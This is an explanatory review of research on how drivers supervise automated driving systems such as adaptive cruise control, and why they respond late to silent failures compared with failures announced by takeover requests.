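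Another possible explanation is that drivers are slow to regain motor control. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* proposes that active steering gives drivers a signal that helps them predict the car's motion, and that automation removes it. Someone who takes the wheel after half an hour without that signal might steer late or badly. This could explain some crashes in which the driver tried to steer, but not those in which the driver never touched the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues measured when drivers began to steer but not how well they steered.

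A second test-track experiment suggests that automation alone does not make people steer late. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues had 17 people drive through a road-work zone manually and after shorter and longer periods of automation. After automation, they began steering no later than in manual driving and none crashed, although their speed and accelerations were slightly higher. Their car issued a takeover request 5 to 6 seconds before the car ahead moved aside and revealed the cones. The researchers could not say whether the effects were smaller than in earlier simulator studies because of the timing of the request or the realistic setting. The automated periods were also shorter than the half-hour drives.

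### What would separate the explanations

Victor and colleagues did not test manual driving with the dummy car or the bag. Pipkorn (2020) explains in *The automation effect* that researchers need this baseline to separate the effect of automation from the difficulty of the event. Most drivers avoided the object, so the task was possible, but the experiments cannot show how much later they steered than they would have without automation. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study that included manual driving, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time to collision, when they supervised automation. This supports a real delay but does not favour any one explanation for it.

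Researchers could test motor control by asking drivers to steer around a marked spot after half an hour of automation, with no hazard and no doubt about who should act. Poor steering would show a motor problem unrelated to expecting the car to avoid obstacles.

To separate expectation from responsibility, researchers would need to ask drivers two questions before the event: what will the car do if something is in the lane, and whose job is it to deal with it? If a driver said "the car will hit it, but that is not my job" and then crashed, that would be evidence against the expectation account. The questions might make drivers more alert, so a comparison group would have to go without them.

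A more direct test of prediction error would vary when the car normally brakes. One group would repeatedly see it start braking gently four seconds before it would reach a stationary object, and the other would see it start braking hard two seconds before. The car would then ignore an object that had been in plain view throughout. In the simplified calculation, with gentle braking set at 2.5 m/s², the first group would respond 1.6 seconds before impact and the second 0.8 seconds before. Confusion about responsibility, poor motor control or low alertness should delay both groups about equally.

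## How a takeover request changes the response

The drivers who hit the garbage bag or the dummy car got no alarm. An alarm as the vehicle ahead swerved would not have changed how the object looked, but it would have given drivers who were waiting for the car to avoid it a clear reason to stop waiting. Predictive processing implies that this is the main benefit of a takeover request for someone already watching the road.

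### How an alert changes the prediction

A sudden alarm is a large prediction error, and it has few possible causes. Anna cannot explain the alarm while believing that the car is handling the situation, so she revises that belief, as the driver in the wrong lane did when other people honked at him. Once Anna no longer expects the ACC to brake, all the looming of the van counts as prediction error.

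In a silent failure, the driver gets no takeover request. Only prediction errors suggest that the automation has stopped working, and these start small, grow slowly and are easy to explain away at first.

The looming prediction model can turn this difference into braking times. In the earlier example, the van was 69.4 metres ahead and braked at 3.5 m/s², and Anna braked after 3.9 seconds. Suppose that an alert makes her stop expecting any help from the ACC. If it sounds as the van starts to brake, she brakes after 2.7 seconds, exactly as she would with ordinary cruise control. An alert after 2 seconds leads her to brake at 3.2 seconds, and an alert after 3 seconds at 3.5. (The calculation again leaves out noise. If she braked in direct response to the alarm, without waiting for the van to loom, she would be faster still.)

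In this example, a takeover request saves an alert driver who is watching the road about a second at best, and less if it comes late. Pipkorn cites a 2002 study by Lee and colleagues in which warnings led to earlier responses if they came well in advance.

Other theories of expectancy make similar predictions. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* describes Seppelt and Lee's model, in which drivers respond to a takeover request immediately if they understand what the automation is doing. If their understanding is wrong, they rely on cues such as the time to collision instead. Faster responses to alerted failures would therefore support expectancy theories in general, without favouring predictive processing over the others.

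### Drivers who are looking elsewhere

If Anna is reading her phone when the van brakes, a silent failure may produce no prediction error. She doesn't know the van has slowed down, so she expects her car to keep its speed, which it does.

Working adaptive cruise control (ACC) would probably have drawn the driver's gaze back to the road by slowing the car, an effect Morando and colleagues found in 2016. A driver who is used to looking up whenever the car slows would be especially at risk, because the habit works well until the ACC fails to brake and there is no cue to look up.

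A driver can hear an audio warning wherever she is looking. In the simulator experiment reported in *Users' response to critical situations in automated driving*, 45 people did a distracting task with their eyes and hands until an audio warning sounded. The warning effectively captured their visual attention. However, everyone received a warning, so the experiment cannot show how much later they would have looked up without one.

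An alert could save a distracted driver much more than a second, since she might not otherwise look up in time. The measured benefit should therefore be smaller in experiments where participants are told to watch the road than in experiments where they are allowed to look away.

### Rebuilding predictions after an alert

Anna may know from the alarm that she has to drive, but not where the other vehicles are or how fast they are moving. If she was following the traffic, she already has detailed predictions to act on. Otherwise, she has to rebuild them before she can steer or brake well.

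Engström and colleagues suggest that having to rebuild predictions slows takeovers at Level 3, and they support this with a figure of 5 to 7 seconds from a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues. But Gold and colleagues gave their drivers either 5 or 7 seconds of warning, so the figures do not measure how long it takes to rebuild predictions. Takeover times in the studies that Pipkorn reviews range from 0.7 to 23.8 seconds, and drivers generally take longer when they have more time available.

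The theory also doesn't specify how long rebuilding should take, so almost any delay would be consistent with it. Situation awareness, an older theory of how people keep track of what is happening around them, would also predict a delay after a distracting task.

Some of the delay may come from physical preparation rather than from predictions. A driver who has been using a tablet has to put it down and take hold of the wheel. If the hazard appears at the same moment as the takeover request, a driver in manual control can respond immediately while the automation user is still getting ready. Pipkorn warns that this design can make automation seem to impair driving when the drivers only needed time to prepare, and she counts the experiment by Gold and colleagues as an example of it.

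Her own road-work experiment avoided the problem by issuing the request before the cones came into view. The drivers steered no later than in manual driving, so 5 to 6 seconds was apparently enough time to prepare and work out what was happening, at least on a test track with little traffic. It is unclear which took longer. Researchers could find out by having people read with their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake, because they would then need to rebuild their predictions but make few movements.

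Drivers may also need much longer to return to normal driving than to take over. The literature review in *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* cites evidence that returning to normal driving can take up to 40 seconds. Drivers might need some of that time to rebuild their predictions about traffic, but they might also need it to get used to the feel of the steering again.

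### Why silence can be reassuring

A car that usually announces its failures gives the driver a reason to relax when it stays quiet. Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect could be. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds of failure = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the ACC has failed / probability of the evidence if it is working)

Suppose Anna puts the odds that her ACC has failed at 1 to 1,000. She then sees the van loom in a way that is 20 times more likely if the ACC has failed than if it is working. The odds of failure rise to 20 to 1,000, which is a chance of about 2%.

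Suppose she also believes that the car announces 95% of its failures. If the ACC has failed, the chance of silence is 5%. If it is working, silence is almost certain. Silence therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 0.05, which cancels the factor of 20 from the looming. Her estimate falls back to about 0.1%, where it was before she saw the van loom.

| What Anna observes | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the ACC has failed |
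|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual yet | 1 | 0.1% |
| Looming, in a car that never gives alerts | 20 | 2% |
| Looming but no alert, in a car that announces 95% of failures | 20 × 0.05 = 1 | 0.1% |
| An alert, if false alerts occur 1 time in 100,000 | 95,000 | 99% |
| An alert, if false alerts occur 1 time in 1,000 | 950 | 49% |

The last two rows ignore looming. They show that a single alert can settle the matter if false alerts are very rare, whereas a driver who has learned to expect false alerts may reasonably hesitate. (The probabilities of a false alert are per occasion on which the van brakes.)

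More evidence can outweigh the absence of an alert. If each further glimpse of the van were independent and equally alarming, Anna would think a failure 89% likely after three glimpses in a car that never gives alerts, but she would need four to be that confident in the car that usually gives them. When the gap is closing quickly, the time needed for one more glimpse could matter.

The result depends on false alerts being rare, since frequent ones would make silence less typical of a working ACC. It also depends on enough time having passed for an alert to sound, because silence is only weak evidence that the ACC is working if the alert normally comes a second later.

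The third assumption, that looming and alerts are independent once Anna knows whether the ACC has failed, may well be false. An ACC that has not detected the van can neither brake for it nor warn about it, so silent failures may also produce the strongest looming. If the same view of the van were 100 times more likely in a silent failure than in normal operation, Anna's estimate would be 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

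Anna's inference is reasonable if the car warns her of 95% of its failures. If it warns her of only half, the chance of failure after the looming and the silence is about 1%, ten times her estimate. At Level 3, the rules encourage her to rely on silence, because they allow her to stop monitoring until she receives a request.

Alerts are still useful, because a driver who is warned of 19 failures out of 20 has to notice only one without help. But that failure may be harder to catch than it would be in a car that never gave alerts.

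Whether drivers treat silence this way is an open question. DEKRA's *great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* describes an experiment in which drivers completed several uneventful laps and then received a takeover request, which was either a false alarm or came with a "sensor malfunction" message. A few minutes later, the car drifted into the oncoming lane without issuing a warning. Drivers could read or work on e-mails throughout.

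The share of time drivers spent watching the traffic rose by about ten percent after either kind of request. This suggests that a request can also make drivers more wary by reminding them that the system has limits. But every driver received a request, so comparing the two kinds cannot show how drivers would have responded to the drift if they had never learned to expect a request. A direct test would train one group on a car that announces nearly all its failures and another on a car that announces none, then give both groups the same silent failure.

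### Silent and alerted failures in the same experiment

*Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* compares silent and alerted failures in a simulator experiment. Sixty-four people who had never driven a car with automation supervised a Level 2 system in a line of three vehicles. They travelled at 65 mph (105 km/h), one second behind the vehicle ahead. After five miles, that vehicle either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. When this happened, one group received a takeover request with a sound and a visual message, and the other group received no request.

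Each participant drove four times, facing an urgent and a milder version of each event. The vehicle ahead braked at 5 or 2 m/s², and the stalled car appeared with 5 or 10 seconds left before a collision.

The urgency of the event clearly affected how quickly people took over. Without an alert, the median driver took longer to take over and had a shorter minimum time to collision, which measures how close the driver came to crashing, but neither difference was significant.

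Eleven of the 256 drives ended in a crash, eight with the stalled car and three after the vehicle ahead braked. The researchers left these drives out of the analysis and don't report how many followed each type of failure. If more of the crashes followed silent failures, excluding them would make silent failures look less harmful than they were.

The researchers call their results a "best case scenario" for silent failures because they had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused. Every drive also contained a failure, so participants soon had reason to expect one. The braking model the researchers fitted to the data is consistent with this expectation, since it included a constant push towards braking that would reach the threshold after 3.3 seconds even with no looming.

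Participants had learned beforehand that the system would issue a takeover request at its limits, and had practised responding to one, so the lack of a request should have reassured them at first. But after the first failure, participants in the silent group had good reason to stop expecting one. Comparing only the first drives would be a better test of whether the lack of a request delayed their responses.

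### A small delay with a large effect

Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, reached a less reassuring conclusion from what appears to be the same experiment. They estimated the size of each effect instead of only testing for statistical significance. On average, silent failures slowed the takeover by too little to matter in practice. But they also brought drivers closer to a collision and led to stronger maximum accelerations, and the researchers judged these effects large enough to matter for safety. The alert's effect on driving after the takeover also depended on the urgency of the situation.

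A small delay can plausibly have a large effect on safety. The following calculation, which is not from either paper, applies the looming prediction model to the event in which the vehicle ahead braked. It uses the gain of 4.8 from the earlier ACC experiment and assumes drivers expected the system to keep a headway of exactly one second. In the alerted case, the takeover request removes that expectation as soon as the vehicle ahead brakes.

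| | Vehicle ahead brakes at 5 m/s² | Vehicle ahead brakes at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Braking begins, alerted | 1.48 s | 2.34 s |
| Braking begins, silent | 2.01 s | 2.95 s |
| Deceleration needed to avoid a collision, alerted | 6.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Deceleration needed to avoid a collision, silent | 7.7 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |

The expected delay is only about half a second, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size. The driver can make up for it by braking slightly harder in the milder event, but must brake much harder in the urgent one to avoid a crash.

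This matches the pattern Alambeigi and McDonald found, but any other explanation for a half-second delay would match it too. The lack of a significant effect on takeover times is therefore weak evidence against the expectancy account, and the later analysis weakly supports it. The two papers are also not independent tests if their data come from the same participants.

Earlier research also shows that the speed and quality of a response should be judged separately. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* reviews 83 studies of takeovers and concludes that takeover requests shorten takeover times. It also associates the requests with more rapid steering corrections, but finds too little evidence to say how they affect braking and following distance. Drivers who have more time to take over usually respond later, but they drive more smoothly and crash less often,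 so a short takeover time may only mean that the driver had little time available.

### Trust after a silent failure

Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, exposed each participant to automation failures with and without a warning, in light and heavy traffic. In each failure, their simulated Level 3 car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. In the drives with a warning, the message "Warning: Please Brake" appeared when the time to collision fell below 5 seconds. Of the 72 volunteers, 50 provided valid data.

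After each drive, participants rated their trust in the system on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.66 with the warning and 3.90 without it. The difference was larger in light traffic (4.96 against 3.89) than in heavy traffic (4.35 against 3.89). The paper covers only trust, so it doesn't show whether the warning made people respond sooner or prevented crashes.

The theory would predict lower trust after a silent failure if drivers had learned to be less confident in the car. However, the rating combined participants' understanding of the system, agreement with its decisions and trust in it. People could also give a higher rating to a car that warns them because it is a better car. Participants gave these ratings after the failures, so the ratings cannot show how trust affected the response.

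### When to start timing

Separate experiments are harder to compare because researchers often start timing at different moments. In an alerted handover, they usually measure takeover time from the request. A silent failure has no request, so they have to start from an event on the road.

Pipkorn's two test-track experiments show how misleading it can be to compare response times measured from different events. Suppose one driver takes the wheel 3 seconds after a takeover request. If the request came 5 seconds before the cones were visible, she is ready 2 seconds before she can see the hazard. Another driver receives no request and steers 1.1 seconds before hitting the garbage bag. Measured from when the bag came into full view, his response took 1.4 seconds, so he seems to have been more than twice as fast, although he was far closer to crashing. Measured from when the bag was first visible,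 his response took about 10 seconds.

A fair comparison has to time both drivers from a shared event, such as the moment the van brakes, and also record how much time was left before a collision when each driver acted. Timing each driver from the first surprising evidence would not make the comparison fair, because an alarm is itself surprising and may sound long before a silent failure becomes noticeable.

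The two experiments have a common starting point but are not a controlled comparison. Drivers crashed only in the experiment without an alert, but the hazards and the length of the automated drives also differed, and only drivers in the road-work experiment were free to stop supervising the car before the request. Pipkorn proposes repeating the bag scenario with automation that issues a takeover request, and varying how long the request comes before the bag is revealed.

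## Watching a system that rarely fails: laboratory evidence and rival explanations

Each driver on the test track met an object in the lane only once, after the car had driven almost faultlessly for half an hour. By then, the driver had both learned to rely on the car and spent that time with little to do, so the crashes cannot show which mattered more. Laboratory tasks can help separate the two, because researchers control how often and how regularly the automation fails, and what else the person has to do.

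### Constant and changing reliability

Some of the best-known experiments come from research on aircraft cockpits. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people operated a simple flight simulation on a computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while the automation monitored a set of gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 people.

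Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from its normal position. The automation usually detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When it missed a fault, it failed silently. A green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key before the computer reset the gauge. Participants knew that the automation was not fully reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

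For one group, the automation caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the other group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but from the second block onwards the group with changing reliability caught more of the automation's failures. That group's detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low.

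If the constant group was split evenly between the two levels, both groups faced an average of nine failures every 20 minutes, so a theory based only on the average failure rate cannot explain the difference. Predictive processing can explain it, because changing reliability keeps producing prediction errors and gives people less reason to become confident. But Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from an older idea by the psychologist Ellen Langer. She proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and that using it again under the same conditions reinforces that view.

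Within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven faults per block did not detect a significantly different share of the failures from people whose automation missed only two. This result is harder for an expectancy theory to explain, because someone who expects frequent failures should watch more closely. However, the comparison probably involved only about six people at each level, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

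Another possible reason is that the computer reset any gauge the person overlooked, so someone who caught two of seven failures might have believed there were only two. People's expectations can only reflect the failures they notice, so someone who rarely looks may never discover that looking is worthwhile. Researchers could test this by telling participants after each block how many failures they had missed.

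When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when other tasks competed for their attention.

### The first failure

Even the more reliable automation in this experiment failed twice every ten minutes, whereas a driver may use ACC for months without a failure. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to that situation in 1996 with automation that failed only once in a half-hour session. When people also had other tasks to do by hand, many missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

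People often respond worse to the first failure of automation than to later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. The drivers who braked sooner at the second ACC failure showed this effect. Averaging responses over many failures can therefore make people look better prepared than they were for the first.

The effect is larger than simple counting would suggest. Suppose Anna starts out as if she had seen ten occasions on which the ACC should brake, including one failure. After another 990 occasions without a failure, she estimates the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. If the ACC then fails once, her estimate roughly doubles, to 2 in 1,001, but she still has little reason to expect another failure the next time the van brakes.

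One failure will make an operator much more wary only if she suspects that something has changed, such as a sensor being damaged. Predictive processing can account for this suspicion through volatility, which is how quickly the situation itself is changing. A large prediction error suggests high volatility, so older experience should count for less.

### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, even when they aren't supervising automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects in an artificial version of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Earlier research on vigilance had found that people miss rare signals, but those signals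 were brief. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening tasks the image stays visible until the person moves on.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, also found the prevalence effect with road hazards. In their first experiment, 16 licensed drivers watched dashboard camera clips, each lasting a third of a second, and reported whether they had seen a hazard. They missed 18.2% of the hazards when half of the clips contained one and 39.7% when only 4% did. In another experiment, drivers missed 36.6% when 10% of the clips contained a hazard and 56.9% when 1% did, although each person saw only five hazards in the 1% condition. Telling people about the effect and urging them to look for rare hazards did not significantly reduce it.

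In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff suggested that people in such experiments often see the target but press the usual key too quickly. Kosovicheva and colleagues therefore let another group of drivers change their answers, but they still missed 34.1% of rare hazards, compared with 18.0% of common ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates two causes of a miss. The person may be worse at telling hazards from harmless scenes (sensitivity), or may require more evidence before reporting a hazard (criterion). In the first experiment, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% as hazards became rare, and sensitivity did not change significantly. The drivers could still tell hazards from harmless scenes but had become less willing to report a hazard.

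This shift can be reasonable. If 4% of clips contain a hazard, the odds against one are 24 to 1 before the clip starts. The best criterion then depends on how bad each kind of mistake is:

evidence needed = odds against a hazard × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

"Evidence needed" means how many times more likely the view must be with a hazard than without one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this ratio is 24. By the usual formulas, an ideal observer with the drivers' sensitivity would then miss about half of the hazards, which is more than the drivers missed. If a miss were 24 times as bad as a false alarm, the observer should need no more evidence than when half of the clips contain a hazard. On a real road, a miss could be far more than 24 times as bad.

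The shift resembles Anna's response when she trusts the ACC: she sees the van looming but takes longer to believe the ACC has failed. This supports the version of the theory in which trust delays belief, although the drivers were only judging clips and had no automation to rely on.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. They found a large shift in criterion when targets were rare and no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data, so the true effect may be smaller than the pooled average.

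The shift was also larger in studies that told people after each trial whether they were right. Without this feedback, the low-prevalence effect disappeared in the road-hazard experiments, and drivers missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones. Feedback after each trial probably teaches people how rare the targets are. Anna gets similar feedback each time she looks up, finds that her ACC is already braking, and learns that she did not need to look. Laboratory feedback is more regular and explicit, though, so the effect may be smaller in real driving.

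Rarity can also change where people look. In baggage searches, people fixate on fewer objects per image as targets become rarer, according to research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A person might therefore miss a rare event because they never looked at it, or because they looked but needed more evidence to decide it was there.

### Older theories of where people look

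In the 1960s John Senders treated a person monitoring instruments as a communication channel. His starting point was a theorem from engineering. If a signal contains no fluctuations faster than W cycles per second, about 2W evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. The amount of information it produces also depends on the typical size of its fluctuations, A, and the error the observer will tolerate, E:

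information rate = 2W × log₂(A/E) bits per second

Suppose Anna is driving without ACC. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the gap to the van fluctuates at up to 0.25 cycles per second, typically by 8 metres, and she wants to know it to within 1 metre. She should look at the road every two seconds, and it provides 1.5 bits per second. Her speed changes more slowly, at up to 0.05 cycles per second, typically by 4 km/h, and she wants to know it to within 2 km/h. She needs to look at the speedometer only every ten seconds, and it provides 0.1 bits per second.

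A working ACC smooths out the gap. If the fluctuations shrink to 2 metres and slow to 0.05 cycles per second, the gap provides only 0.1 bits per second, the same as the speedometer, and Anna needs to look at it no more often. These rates describe normal operation, and a failure that happens once in several years barely affects them. Someone who looked at the road at the ideal rate for a working ACC could therefore easily miss the moment it stopped working.

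SEEV, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed later, adds other reasons for looking. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form, the attractiveness of a place to look is

score = s × salience − ef × effort + ex × expectancy + v × value

The lowercase letters are weights. Salience is how much a location stands out, effort is how hard it is to move the gaze there, expectancy is how often new information appears there, and value is how much that information matters. The example below sets all the weights to 1 and uses invented scores.

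| | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, ACC off | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Road, ACC on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Dashboard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If Anna divides her attention in proportion to the totals, she gives the road 80% of it without ACC and 71% with ACC. She expects much less to happen on the road with ACC, but she still gives it most of her attention because of its value.

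Much of what predictive processing implies about monitoring already follows from these models. For example, Senders and SEEV both imply that a driver will look less often at a system that seldom surprises her, and neither requires any claims about the brain. Some evidence also supports giving value a separate term, as SEEV does. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, prevalence influenced search more than reward did when the two conflicted, but people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were distributed unequally than when they were equal. A theory based only on how much people expect to learn would leave out this effect of reward.

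Predictive processing adds an account of what happens after the driver looks. SEEV predicts where Anna will look, so it can explain why she misses the start of a failure while reading a message. It does not explain why a driver on the test track could watch a garbage bag approach and wait for the car to steer around it. In predictive processing, the same expectation affects both how often a driver looks and how she interprets what she sees.

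### Inattention as misjudged uncertainty

Predictive processing can also describe how the time between glances changes with experience. Kujala and Lappi (2021), in *Inattention and Uncertainty in the Predictive Brain*, define inattention as misjudged uncertainty. They object to inferring from a crash that the driver was inattentive, since drivers constantly look away without crashing. A useful definition has to identify inattention whether or not anything goes wrong.

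One example is a driver keeping to her lane while something blocks her view. Researchers create this situation with a screen or glasses that the driver can clear for a moment by pressing a button. While she cannot see, her brain predicts several paths the car might be taking. These paths spread out over time, and she looks again when they have spread too far or when one reaches the edge of the road. If the view then differs greatly from her prediction, she should become uncertain faster next time and look again sooner. If her errors are repeatedly small, she can reasonably wait longer.

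Suppose a driver looks at the road whenever her uncertainty about the car's position reaches 40 centimetres. She looks every two seconds if that uncertainty grows by 20 centimetres per second, but only every eight seconds if a long run of accurate predictions has slowed the growth to 5 centimetres per second. Looking every eight seconds may be appropriate on a straight, empty road, but it becomes inattention if the road starts to bend and she does not look more often.

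Kujala and Lappi's account implies, surprisingly, that more attentive drivers should feel less sure of the situation while they look away. They imagine more paths, some of them extreme, so they become uncertain sooner.

The account also suggests why rare failures are so difficult to anticipate. Kujala and Lappi propose that after repeated small errors, the brain reasonably considers fewer possibilities and drops the most extreme ones, which for an ACC user include a complete failure to brake. If Anna imagined 1,000 possible outcomes and the true chance of failure was 1 in 1,000, there would be a 63% chance that at least one included a failure. If she imagined only 50, the chance would be 5%. Adjusting to small errors in this way could therefore remove the only possibility that would have made her look.

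Her uncertainty would then match everything she had seen of the ACC and still be badly wrong. Calling this inattention requires an outside standard, such as the manufacturer's failure data. Kujala and Lappi do not test their account with new data, and they acknowledge that the brain might instead respond to a large error by accepting less uncertainty before looking. They offer a testable prediction that the size of the brain's response to a prediction error should be related to how much more often the driver looks afterwards.

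### Complacency

Pilots and safety investigators usually describe poor monitoring of automation as complacency. A 1976 coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reporting system defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to poor vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". That assumption is itself an expectation, so the complacency and expectancy explanations overlap. But if complacency is a fixed view formed early on, as Langer's idea suggests, failures should do little to change it, whereas an expectation should change as evidence of failure builds up.

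At the end of the gauge experiment, the researchers switched off the automation for 20 minutes, so participants had to detect every fault themselves. The constant group improved but did not reach the level of the group with changing reliability. The improvement suggests that people were learning, and the remaining gap suggests that something persisted, perhaps a fixed view of the automation or just a habit of looking elsewhere. In the ACC simulator, a single failure made drivers brake sooner at the next one. Having to brake for a van clearly shows a driver that she must sometimes act, but a person who overlooks a gauge fault may get no such evidence. Both results fit the idea that people change their expectations only when they notice failures.

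### Declining vigilance

Vigilance research offers another explanation, that people detect fewer events the longer they watch. Like any loss of alertness, this decline should affect events of all kinds and ease after a rest, whereas a learned expectation should persist after the rest.

The gauge experiment fits the expectancy account better on each point. Both groups spent the same time on the task, yet people whose automation changed in reliability detected failures at a high rate from the fourth block on. Detection also differed significantly between the groups in the first block of every later session, when everyone had just started again. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they steered or managed the fuel, although a difference might be expected if constant reliability had made people generally less alert.

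Evidence from simulated driving gives more support to the vigilance explanation. In a 2018 experiment by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, people supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. They detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on. A change in expectancy could explain some of this if participants began by expecting more hazards than they met. In that case, most of the decline should come early, while they are learning how rare hazards are. A decline that continued long after they had learned this would support the vigilance explanation.

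Separating sensitivity from criterion does not settle whether low alertness or expectancy explains missed failures, because low alertness may also shift the criterion. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite work in which a criterion shift explained the decline in detection over time. Molloy and Parasuraman's results for late failures are also ambiguous, because people who had watched for longer had also seen the automation work for longer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving people a long rest just before the failure. People should then detect it about as well as at the start if they had been tired, but still miss it if they had learned to rely on the automation.

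### Passive fatigue

Passive fatigue is a loss of alertness from having too little to do. It should be worst when a person has only a reliable system to watch, and extra tasks should help. Parasuraman and colleagues found the opposite. People monitored the gauges very well when they had nothing else to do, but poorly when they were also flying the simulated aircraft. Greenlee and colleagues' participants also rated watching the road as demanding and stressful, which suggests the effort of monitoring tired them more than idleness did.

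These results do not rule out passive fatigue on real roads. The sessions in the gauge experiment lasted only half an hour, and a person concentrating on an experiment may stay alert longer than a commuter on a familiar motorway. One driver on the test track fell asleep within that time, and the lower gain model's slightly better fit in the ACC simulator is also consistent with reduced alertness.

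The causes could reinforce each other. A tired driver who looks up less often notices fewer times when the adaptive cruise control brakes late, and so becomes more confident in it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when control of a task moved between them and the computer. Doing the task by hand might have made them more alert or reminded them that faults occur. Testing how they responded to an unrelated event, such as an unexpected tone, would help distinguish these explanations.

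## Instructions, practice and displays that change what supervisors expect

Taking over a task from time to time may remind a person that the automation can fail. If a wrong expectation delays Anna's response, someone could also correct it more directly by telling her what her ACC cannot do or letting her practise with failures. A display could show her what the ACC detects and is about to do, so that she can spot a mistake before the car makes it. Any of these might make her respond sooner and still not prevent a crash, so faster responses and fewer crashes need separate evidence.

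### Telling people what the automation cannot do

A general warning that the ACC sometimes fails should do very little, according to a simple extension of the looming prediction model. Suppose Anna thinks the ACC will brake with probability p, and reduces the looming she expects from a working ACC accordingly. The evidence for braking is then

A = k · [ln(starting gap / actual gap) − p · ln(starting gap / expected gap)]

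For the earlier example with the van 69.4 metres ahead, the same simplified calculation gives:

| Anna's confidence that the ACC will brake | Braking begins | Deceleration needed to avoid the van |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.9 s | 5.4 m/s² |
| 90% | 3.8 s | 5.1 m/s² |
| 50% | 3.2 s | 4.3 m/s² |
| 0% | 2.7 s | 3.7 m/s² |

If the ACC fails once in 1,000 times, an accurate warning still leaves Anna 99.9% confident that it will work and saves her almost no time. An instruction about a particular situation could help much more. If she knows that her ACC does not respond to stationary vehicles, she should expect no help with them but can still rely on it behind moving ones.

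A supervisor also has to recognise the situation in time. Some test-track drivers crashed even after a class about this kind of failure. In predictive processing terms, the class may have changed their general beliefs about the system without changing what they predicted from moment to moment.

Exaggerating the risk would make drivers more cautious, but drivers who expect no help from the ACC will often brake when it would have handled the situation, as some participants in the ACC simulator did. Such drivers may then see little point in using it.

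### Practising failures

Experiencing a failure lets a driver learn how it looks and feels as it develops, which an instruction can't do. Experience of one failure made drivers in the ACC simulator brake sooner at the next, but it did not prevent every crash on the test track.

The effect of practice could also wear off. Suppose the ACC should brake ten times during Anna's training and fails to do so five times. If she estimates its failure rate by counting, she finishes the training thinking that it fails half the time. After another 90 occasions on which it works, her estimate falls to 5 in 100, and in the model she again brakes after 3.8 seconds instead of 3.2. If the ACC brakes 15 times on each trip to work, this takes six trips.

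People may well remember a frightening failure for longer than simple counting implies. Learning should also last longer if it concerns a particular situation. Ordinary drives behind moving vehicles, for example, would give Anna no reason to change her mind about stationary ones. To test how long learning lasts, researchers would have to train some drivers and not others, let them all use a reliable ACC for months, and then make it fail. The ACC simulator study tested its drivers within an hour or so of their first failure, which is too soon to show any fading.

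### When the automation fails in every trial

Repeated failures are convenient for researchers because each participant provides several responses. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, used a silent failure in every automated trial. They compared two ways of sharing the steering to study whether drivers feel in control of an automated car and responsible for it.

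In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation steer together, and each can sense the other's force on the wheel. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. If the driver applies more than a slight force to the wheel, the automation stops steering, then gradually resumes once the driver has stopped pushing for a second.

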